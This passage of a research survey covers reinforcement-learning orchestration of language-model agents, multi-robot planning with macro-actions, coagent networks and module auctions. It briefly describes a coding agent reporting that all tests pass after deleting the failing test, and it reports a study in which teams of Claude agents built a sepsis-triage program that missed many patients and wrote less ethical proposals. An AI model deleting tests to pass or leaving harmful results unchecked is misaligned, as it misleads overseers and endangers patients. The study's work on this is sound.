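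Conductor learned to adapt the workflow to the task. It typically used two workers on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and three or four on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Its best programming workflows had Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked far better than having GPT-5 plan. A 3-billion-parameter version learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Unlike ordinary routers, Conductor also writes instructions for the workers, and Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to the larger model writing better ones.

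In the main comparison, every worker had a limit of 4,096 tokens and used the minimum amount of reasoning. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with costs in US cents. Mixture-of-Agents asks all the workers and has one model combine their answers. MasRouter picks models, roles and a pattern of collaboration from fixed lists.

| Method | Average score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
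|---|---|---|---|
| RouterDC (one model per query) | 52.4 | 840 | 0.6 |
| MasRouter | 56.9 | 4,970 | 1.3 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 62.1 | 11,203 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 64.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Conductor | 72.4 | 1,820 | 2.4 |

Nielsen and colleagues write that only RouterDC had a lower inference cost than Conductor, but in their own figures MasRouter's was lower too. All three other methods that combine or choose among workers scored lower than Gemini alone. Giving Gemini five times as many tokens raised its average to 67.6, still well below Conductor's.

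When the workers could reason without restriction, Conductor's lead over the best single worker on the same four benchmarks fell from 8.2 points to 1.1. A workflow with a planner, a programmer and a checker supplies reasoning that a restricted worker lacks, but an unrestricted worker can do much of it alone. Over all seven benchmarks in this setting, Conductor averaged 77.3 and GPT-5 averaged 74.8. Conductor beat the best worker on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. The largest gain, on GPQA Diamond, amounts to about five of 198 questions.

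Conductor writes its workflow before any worker starts, so it can't change it if the first worker fails. A recursive version can read the result and either accept it or write a new workflow. After 20 more training updates, this version improved from 37.8% to 40.0% on BigCodeBench, another programming test, and from 81.3% to 82.3% on GPQA Diamond. Its score on a mathematics competition didn't change. On BigCodeBench, it gave more of the work to Claude and Gemini after GPT-5's answers failed.

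Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version of Conductor on random subsets of the workers. Using only the open models, it outperformed Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, but those models had all been among its workers in training. Conductor refers to workers by number and learns their strengths from reward, so what it has learned about worker 2 may be wrong if a different model is given that number.

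### DeOrch: planning without knowing the workers

Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, keep knowledge of the workers out of the orchestrator. Their system, DeOrch, has a planner that learns by reinforcement learning and a separate matcher that picks workers. It handles a task in four steps:

1. The planner, based on Qwen3-8B, divides the task into subtasks and states which depend on which. It has no information about the workers.
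2. The matcher describes how well the available workers suit each subtask, without identifying them.
3. The planner decides how many workers each subtask needs and how they should work together. They can answer separately and combine the results, debate, propose answers for another worker to choose from, or review one worker's draft. A single worker can also act alone.
4. The matcher assigns particular workers, and they carry out the plan.

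The matcher relies on a fixed set of probe tasks. Every worker attempts each probe once, and the matcher records a 1 for success and a 0 for failure. To estimate how well worker $w$ suits subtask $s$, it averages the worker's results, giving more weight to probes whose text resembles the subtask:

$$\hat u_w(s) = \sum_j \alpha_j(s)\, o_{w,j}.$$

Here $o_{w,j}$ is the result on probe $j$, and the weights $\alpha_j(s)$ sum to 1. Near-duplicate probes get less weight, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the estimate. Adding a new worker only requires running it on the probes, without retraining the planner or the matcher.

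For example, suppose three probes have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Worker A passes the first two, B only the first and C only the third, so their scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A is the best single worker. B adds nothing to a team with A, but C passes the one probe that A fails. The matcher's rule for teams balances a worker's own score against what it adds to the team, so it may choose C over B as A's partner.

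The planner receives a description made up of six numbers, including the best worker's score, how much a second worker could add, and how closely the probes resemble the subtask.

DeOrch also assigns credit separately to the two planning decisions. In training, it samples several ways to divide a task and several collaboration plans for each division. Suppose it tries two divisions with two plans each. One plan for the first division succeeds, and the other three plans fail. The table compares the resulting advantages, with costs ignored, to those from one shared average.

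| Attempt | Result | Shared advantage | Credit for the division | Credit for the collaboration plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1, plan 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Division 1, plan 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Division 2, plan 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Division 2, plan 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The shared method penalises the first division whenever a bad plan spoils it, and it penalises plans that could not succeed because the division was bad. DeOrch avoids both problems. It also multiplies the collaboration plan's reward, but not the division's, by $e^{-\beta c}$, where $c$ is the number of worker calls and $\beta$ sets how strongly extra calls are penalised.

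Once in use, DeOrch can refine its choice of workers with a bandit, a method for learning which choice works best while still trying the others. It keeps a probability distribution over corrections to the matcher's scores, draws a correction from it before each task, and updates the distribution with the final result. Performance on held-out tasks rose from 51.3 to 52.9 after 15,000 examples.

Wu and Lu tested the system with six small open models as workers on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, planning, tool use and questions that require several facts. They then replaced the workers with four models not used in training and switched the bandit off. The table gives average scores.

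| Method | Six original workers | Calls per task | Four new workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 1.0 | 40.8 |
| All workers in parallel | 46.0 | 7.0 | 47.5 |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 6.2 | 40.9 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 49.1 | 5.6 | not reported |
| DeOrch | 51.5 | 5.4 | 50.2 |

With the new workers, Conductor's lead over the best single worker fell from 4.8 points to 0.1, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to the old ones. DeOrch's lead fell less, from 12.3 points to 9.4. Wu and Lu adapted Conductor to small workers, so its scores here don't contradict its results with stronger models. The comparison omits MAS-Orchestra, which learns to divide tasks and choose forms of collaboration but not to select workers. Including it would have shown whether DeOrch transfers well because of its matcher or because its planner doesn't depend on particular workers.

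Training the planner was essential. The same system averaged 38.3 with an untrained planner and 36.6 with a larger general-purpose model as planner, both worse than the best single worker. Of the changes to the planner, separate credit brought the largest gain, from 49.6 to 51.9. A version that kept the learned division but always gave each subtask to one worker scored 50.4 with only 1.7 calls per task, so it must have divided most tasks into only one or two parts. Full DeOrch scored 1.1 points higher than this version but used about three times as many calls.

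The matcher contributed less than the planner. In a separate test on tasks similar to the probes, it chose a successful worker 70.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for always using the best worker and 82.7% for perfect choices. On types of task missing from the probes, its lead over always using the best worker shrank to 0.2 points. Single-query routers have the same difficulty predicting which model will succeed on a particular question.

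### Choosing again as the work proceeds

DeOrch and the basic Conductor both fix their plans in advance. *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) describes a system that chooses a model at every step of a task. A coordinating model decides which role is needed next, such as analyst or programmer. A router then chooses a language model to fill that role, based on the progress so far and the remaining budget.

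ProgRouter measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, using signals such as the share of requirements met and whether recent steps have helped. A predictor estimates how much each model $m$ would add. The router picks the model with the highest score:

$$V (1 - g)\, \hat y(m) - Q \left( E(m) - \tilde E \right) - \text{budget penalties}.$$

Here $g$ is current progress, $\hat y(m)$ the predicted gain, $E(m)$ the energy the model would use, $\tilde E$ the target for average energy per task, and $V$ a constant. The variable $Q$ tracks how far past tasks have exceeded the energy target. If the target is 4,800 joules, a task that uses 5,300 raises $Q$ by 500, and a next task that uses 4,500 lowers it by 300. The budget penalties grow as a task uses up its own time and energy.

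The predictor learns from the change in measured progress after each step, so training doesn't have to wait for the end of the task. This makes credit assignment easier, but the router can only be as good as the progress measure, and people have to define the milestones for that measure for each kind of task.

On the programming test HumanEval Plus, with an energy target of 4,800 joules, ProgRouter solved 93.0% of tasks using 4,796 joules. It sent 84% of its calls to a model with half a billion parameters. On its own, that model solved 19% of tasks and used 5,952 joules because it needed so many attempts. MasRouter, which chooses models before the work starts, solved 90.9% using 4,483 joules.

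On each of the four benchmarks, at least one large model used alone scored higher than ProgRouter but exceeded the energy target, sometimes only slightly. On MBPP, another programming test, the largest model solved 93.9% of the problems and exceeded the target by 7%, while ProgRouter solved 79.4% with 25% less energy than the target allowed. Routing at every step made sense on MBPP only if the target could not be exceeded.

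### How far a delegation is an option

Handing a subtask to one worker and waiting for the answer closely resembles running an option under call-and-return execution. The worker follows its own policy for a variable time and determines when to stop. If its behaviour depends only on the state when it starts, which includes the text the orchestrator sends, and on what happens afterwards, the theorem of Sutton and colleagues applies and the orchestrator's problem is a semi-MDP. The theorem doesn't apply if the worker's behaviour also depends on an earlier job that isn't part of the state.

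Several of these systems make too few decisions for the semi-MDP to matter. A single-query router chooses once. The basic Conductor chooses a complete workflow at the start and can't choose again after a worker returns its result. Its recursive version and ProgRouter choose again after seeing results, so they fit the model better.

In a May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang treats options only as an analogy for sub-agents. Options are usually predefined behaviours, whereas sub-agents exchange messages, call tools and return summaries. The orchestrator can also create new sub-agents during a task, so the set of agents isn't fixed.

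Each of these differences can break an assumption of the semi-MDP. If two sub-agents talk while they work, what one does depends on the other as well as on its own instructions. A summary can also hide differences that matter. Two programming agents may both report that all tests pass, one after fixing the fault and the other after deleting the failing test. The orchestrator receives the same sentence in both cases, although the best next step differs. In the four rooms, by contrast, an option's end state was fully visible. Finally, a semi-MDP runs one choice at a time, while an orchestrator may start many sub-agents at once.

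Zhang therefore describes a run as an orchestration trace, a graph whose nodes are events such as decisions, messages, tool calls and returned summaries. Its links show which events depended on which. The graph can branch when the orchestrator starts several sub-agents and join when it combines their results. An ordinary sequence of states and actions is the special case with no branches. Zhang offers this as a way to organise the research and gives no new guarantees about learning.

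The survey divides orchestration into five decisions:

1. When to create a sub-agent.
2. Which sub-agent should receive a task.
3. What the agents should communicate.
4. How to combine their results.
5. When to stop and give the final answer.

Conductor most directly learns the second and third decisions, through its worker numbers, subtasks and access lists. For the fifth, when to stop, Zhang found no method explicitly trained by reinforcement learning in a pool of 84 works collected up to 4 May 2026. The pool is one researcher's selection, not a complete record of the field. The systems in it stopped when an outside check confirmed the answer or when they reached a fixed number of steps. Deciding when the whole system should stop differs from an option's stopping rule, which here corresponds to a worker deciding that its own subtask is done.

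*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has since come closer to training the stopping decision. Its orchestrator sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks, assigns workers and reads the results, then either sets another goal or gives its final answer. Reinforcement learning directly trains the goals and plans, with a reward for lower cost. The orchestrator learns when to stop only as a side effect. By the end of training it used about 27 steps per task, compared with 36 for a version trained with standard GRPO.

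Learning when to create a sub-agent is also hard because the orchestrator never observes the result of the choice it didn't make. Suppose it succeeds on 50% of tasks when it creates a sub-agent and on 90% when it doesn't. Sub-agents may still help if it creates them only for hard tasks. A fair comparison requires trying both choices from the same point in the same task.

Liu and colleagues make this kind of comparison for goals and plans. During training, they return to an earlier point in a run, sample a different goal or plan, and redo the rest of the task. When they used independent runs instead, average performance fell from 52.3 to 48.8 on mathematics and from 14.2 to 10.0 on research questions, and the workers wrote more text.

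Orchestrators can also collapse. Zhang describes one that stops creating sub-agents and does everything itself, and another that sends nearly all the work to one slightly better agent. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, counters the first failure with rewards for working in parallel and for sub-agents that finish their tasks, and reduces both rewards to zero during training. Its K2.5 model learned to direct up to 100 sub-agents this way. Zhang found no general remedy for the second failure, which resembles a router collapsing onto one module.

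## Warehouse robots and other teams: parts that act at the same time

When an orchestrator starts several workers at once, they rarely finish together, so a system that runs several options in parallel also needs a rule for when to choose again.

In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (2001), Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan compared two rules for when to choose new options. The system can wait until every option has stopped, or it can interrupt the others and choose again as soon as one stops. In *Learning to Take Concurrent Actions* (2002), they added a compromise called "continue", in which the system replaces only the options that have stopped and lets the others keep running.

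### Two robots, three steps and five steps

Suppose robot A's job takes three steps and robot B's takes five. Each robot starts another job of the same kind whenever the rule allows, and an interrupted job can resume where it left off. The table covers the first 15 steps.

| Rule | Steps at which the system chooses | Jobs A finishes | Jobs B finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all | 5, 10, 15 | 3 | 3 |
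| Stop all when one finishes | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Continue | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 | 5 | 3 |

Waiting for both jobs to finish leaves A idle for two of every five steps. The other two rules give the same result here because the system always sends B back to its unfinished job. These two rules differ if A discovers at step 3 that it needs help. Stopping everything lets the system redirect B at once, while under "continue" B is unavailable until step 5. But if B lost its progress with every interruption and the system restarted both jobs whenever A finished, B would never finish its job.

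When durations are random, stopping all makes the typical run shorter than either option, and waiting for all makes it longer. If the two options stop with probabilities $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ at each step, the chance that at least one stops is

$$1 - (1 - \beta_1)(1 - \beta_2).$$

If the two options stop with probabilities of 1/3 and 1/5 at each step, they last three and five steps on average. The chance that at least one stops at a given step is 7/15. The system therefore chooses again every 2.1 steps on average if it stops both options when the first one ends, and every 5.9 steps if it waits for both to end.

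Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan proved that the best achievable values always rank in the same order, though ties are possible:

$$V_{\text{one at a time}} \leq V_{\text{wait for all}} \leq V_{\text{continue}} \leq V_{\text{stop all}}.$$

Stopping all the options works best because the system can choose the interrupted ones again, so it has every choice that "continue" allows and more. This assumes that choosing an option again has the same effect as letting it keep running.

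The theorem of Sutton and colleagues also extends to parallel options. Choosing among sets of options still gives a semi-MDP if the options are Markov and control separate parts of the state. For example, an agent can pick up a key while walking, but it can't walk to two rooms at once. The Markov condition matters because the system may have to choose while an option is still running. An option that circles a room twice before leaving isn't Markov, because the current state doesn't show how many laps remain.

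In their first experiment, Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan added locked doors to the four rooms. Picking up a key took six steps, and the agent could drop it afterward. An agent limited to one option at a time walked to the door and then got the key, while an agent with parallel options got the key on the way. The parallel agent learned a better policy by waiting for all its options to finish than by stopping them all when one finished, although the theory ranks stopping higher. They suggest that waiting made outcomes less random during learning.

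The 2002 experiment had two keys with different pick-up times and ran for 500,000 trials. This time, as the theory predicts, stopping all did slightly better than "continue". But "continue" learned faster, so it may be the better choice when training is limited.

### When each robot chooses alone

All three rules assume one decision-maker that knows the full state and chooses for everyone. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, study teams with no such decision-maker. They use the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which several agents share one reward but each receives only its own observations. A planner can write all the agents' policies in advance, but each agent must follow its own without knowing what the others have observed.

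The macro-actions in their model are options that depend only on what one robot observes. For instance, a robot driving to a room uses its own sensors to steer and to detect that it has arrived. When the macro-action ends, the robot receives a summary called a macro-observation. It then chooses its next macro-action based on its own history of macro-actions and macro-observations, while the other robots continue their own macro-actions.

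For any one robot, this is no longer a simple semi-MDP. Suppose a robot is waiting beside a box that takes two robots to move. How long it waits depends on what its teammates are doing, which it can't observe. Two situations that look identical to the robot may therefore have different distributions of outcomes and durations. The team's choices also don't all end at the same time, so it is unclear over which period to add up the reward.

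The planner solves the second problem by calculating values one primitive step at a time and keeping track of which macro-actions are running. If two robots are running $m_1$ and $m_2$ when the world reaches state $s'$, the value on arrival is

$$\begin{aligned} U = {} & \beta_1 \beta_2\, V(m_1', m_2', s') + \beta_1 (1 - \beta_2)\, V(m_1', m_2, s') \\ & + (1 - \beta_1) \beta_2\, V(m_1, m_2', s') + (1 - \beta_1)(1 - \beta_2)\, V(m_1, m_2, s'), \end{aligned}$$

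where $m_1'$ and $m_2'$ are newly chosen macro-actions. This is the value on arrival from intra-option learning, extended to two robots. With stopping probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, both robots choose again 10% of the time, only the first 40%, only the second 10%, and neither 40%. The number of cases doubles with each extra robot, and Amato and colleagues leave scaling to large teams for future work.

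### The warehouse experiments

The warehouse has two depots, a drop-off area, one large box and two small ones. Each box is equally likely to be in either depot. A robot can push a small box alone, but the large box takes two robots. Each robot observes its own location, any robot within about a metre, the nearest box if it is in a depot, and the size of any box it is holding.

Amato and colleagues ran the resulting plans on real robots and first reported this in *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (2014). In the version without communication, two robots went to different depots. One found the large box and waited beside it. The other delivered a small box, returned to check the depots, found its teammate and helped push the large box.

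In another version, three robots could send either of two signals to a nearby robot. The signals had no preset meaning, so the planner had to work out how to use them. In its plan, a robot that found the large box in depot 1 went to a waiting area between the depots. When a teammate arrived, the robot sent signal 1, and the teammate then came to help. The planner also found a use for coloured lights visible from the waiting area.

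With three robots, the planner's simulation had 2,460,375 states. In the version without communication, a planner that searched by sampling policies took 87 minutes to plan nine steps ahead. Another planner, which built policies backwards from the last step, took 45 hours to find a plan of almost equal value and ran out of memory at ten steps.

A smaller benchmark measures the effect of macro-actions more directly. Two agents that cannot observe each other have to meet in a corner of a 3-by-3 grid. For a task of 200 steps, the same type of planner took 517 seconds with macro-actions and 13,875 seconds with primitive actions. The values were almost identical, at 194.4 and 193.4. The times come from different machines, so the 27-fold difference is approximate. The macro-actions also suited the task unusually well, because each led directly to one of the two possible meeting places.

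### Learning without waiting for teammates

The warehouse planner needs a model or a simulator. In *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Tan and Amato (2022) developed methods that let robots learn from experience, though the macro-actions are still supplied in advance. Their main method gives every robot its own policy and its own critic. The critics can use information from the whole team during training, but afterwards each policy needs only its own robot's history.

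Each robot updates its policy when its own macro-action ends. If robot $i$'s macro-action lasted $\tau_i$ steps and earned a discounted team reward of $r_i$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = r_i + \gamma^{\tau_i} V_i(x') - V_i(x),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the team's information at the start and end of that macro-action. A simpler method with one shared critic starts a new reward sum whenever any robot finishes, which gives the wrong sum for the others. Suppose the team gets a reward of −1 per step, without discounting, and A and B start together on jobs of three and five steps. When B finishes, the shared sum covers only the two steps since A finished and equals −2. B's own sum is −5. The shared version makes long jobs look too cheap, much like discounting a long option only once.

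Xiao and colleagues tested their methods on pushing boxes, preparing food in a simulated kitchen, and delivering tools in a warehouse. The methods learned high-quality solutions, while methods using primitive actions did not. They also ran the learned policies on real robots. *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the tool task, in which a robot arm finds tools and two mobile robots take them to a person at work. Delivering the right tool earns a reward of 100. Finding a tool takes six steps and handing it over takes four, so the arm has to start looking for the next tool before the person needs it.

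Handling each robot's timing separately matters less when macro-actions are short. *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that robots in a small box-pushing world often start and finish together. In larger worlds they drive for longer, so they choose their next macro-actions at different times.

When a method learns a value for the whole team's combination of macro-actions, the combination with the highest value may require a busy robot to switch macro-actions before it has finished. *ToMacVF* (2025) handles this during training with the same "continue" rule, maximising only over the choices of robots that have finished while the others keep their current macro-actions.

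### Coagents: local learning from a shared reward

A single agent can also consist of parts that learn separately. In a coagent network, which Philip Thomas introduced in 2011, every part is a small policy with its own inputs and random outputs. A part's inputs may include the outputs of other parts, and some of the parts' outputs are the agent's actions.

The coagent policy gradient theorem states that each part can calculate its share of the whole network's gradient from local information and the shared return. If part $i$ receives input $x_t$ and produces output $u_t$, then

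$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \gamma^t G_t\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(u_t \mid x_t) \right].$$

As with HiPER's gradient, the log-probability of everything the network does is a sum over its parts, and $\theta_i$ appears only in part $i$'s terms.

For example, suppose two parts each output 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if both output 1 and 0 otherwise. If they output 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected reward is $pq$, and its slope with respect to $p$ is $q$. The first part's REINFORCE estimate of this slope uses only its own output and probability and the shared reward. At $p = q = 0.5$, the estimate is $1/p = 2$ a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, the correct slope.

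The original theorem assumed that every part runs at every step. *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Nota and Thomas, 2020) extended it to parts that run at different times. A part that doesn't run keeps its last output. If the state includes these stored outputs, a part that doesn't run repeats its output with probability 1, so the gradient of the log probability is 0. Each part's update therefore includes only the steps at which it ran.

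The option-critic is a special case of an asynchronous coagent network. Its option policies, stopping rules and policy over options are all coagents, and the policy over options runs only when a stopping rule ends the current option. The asynchronous theorem gives the gradients for all of them without a separate derivation like that of Bacon and colleagues. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe routing networks as another special case of coagent networks.

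The theorem gives the correct gradient on average, but the estimates can be very noisy. If 100 parts contribute independent amounts to the return, with equal variance, the return has 100 times the variance of any one contribution. A part that learns from the return alone has to detect its own effect within that noise. Zhang describes a similar problem, called credit diffusion, in teams of language models that all receive the same credit. Following the gradient also leads only to a local optimum. In the example, if both parts almost always output 0, neither gains much from changing alone.

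### Auctions: paying for the right to act

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the shared return with payments between parts. At each step, every module bids for the right to act. The highest bidder acts, collects any reward from the environment, and receives the price that the next winner pays. Its profit is

$$r + \gamma \times (\text{next winner's payment}) - (\text{its own payment}).$$

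The researchers want each module $m$ to bid $Q(s,m)$, the optimal value of letting it act in state $s$. If they do, the highest bidder is the best choice, so an auction among self-interested modules produces the best policy for the whole system. In the corridor, the module that moves right would bid the values that Q-learning finds, such as 10 in cell 4 and 9 in cell 3.

If winners paid their own bids, they could profit by bidding less than the true value. Chang and colleagues therefore use a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose acting is worth 10 to module A and 8 to module B. If both bid truthfully, A wins and pays 8, for a profit of 2. Raising its bid would not help A, and if it bid below 8 it would lose the auction and miss that profit. If B bid 11, it would win but pay 10 for a turn worth only 8 to it.

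But the previous winner then receives only 8 for bringing the system to a state worth 10, so it learns to undervalue its own action. Giving every module a duplicate fixes this, because A and its copy both bid 10, which makes the price 10 as well. Truthful bidding is now an equilibrium, meaning that no module gains if it alone changes its bid. However, the modules aren't guaranteed to reach this equilibrium by learning.

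In small test problems, duplicates brought the learned bids closer to the true values. Chang and colleagues also held auctions among ready-made options in a two-room gridworld, where the modules adapted to a new task more efficiently than a single policy choosing among the same options. In a third experiment, the modules were image transformations that learned to work in combination so that a fixed classifier could recognise altered digits. These tasks were all small, and only one module acted at a time, so they don't test the warehouse's parallel timing problems.

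### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Teams of language-model agents divide up work as the warehouse robots do. Zhang notes that Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.6 system. Dividing the work can leave no agent responsible for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem by comparing teams with single agents running the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

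In the main experiment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases. The business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. Meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 of the sepsis patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if no one else were treated, so the agents had to trade one goal against the other.

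Each team had a manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts and assigned one to each coder. The coders could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

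The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists use to explain why bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had found that it missed sepsis patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Agents in teams also tended to keep to their assigned parts even when they noticed a harmful result.

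The next table shows how much each arrangement improved the safety score over the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The middle column gives the share of the sepsis improvement that testing, discovering and fixing account for statistically. In the second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis, points gained | Share explained | Recommender, points gained |
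|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders and was responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, naming a lead closed the average gap, although it worked unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

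The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, hardly changed how often agents tested the program. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own parts, which would explain why it worked best together with a lead.

The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is weaker on the recommender. Testing, discovering and fixing explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and the effect was not statistically significant. Naming a lead had almost no effect by itself. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest on the recommender, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task did not predict its results on the other. Even on sepsis, the shares in the table don't prove that these behaviours caused the improvement, because the researchers assigned the team designs at random but only observed the testing and fixing.

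In a third set of tests, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as help evading sanctions. Another model scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7. With prompts that put business first, Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.8 to 0.95 points lower than a single agent. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's, and combining the lead with a safety document worked best.
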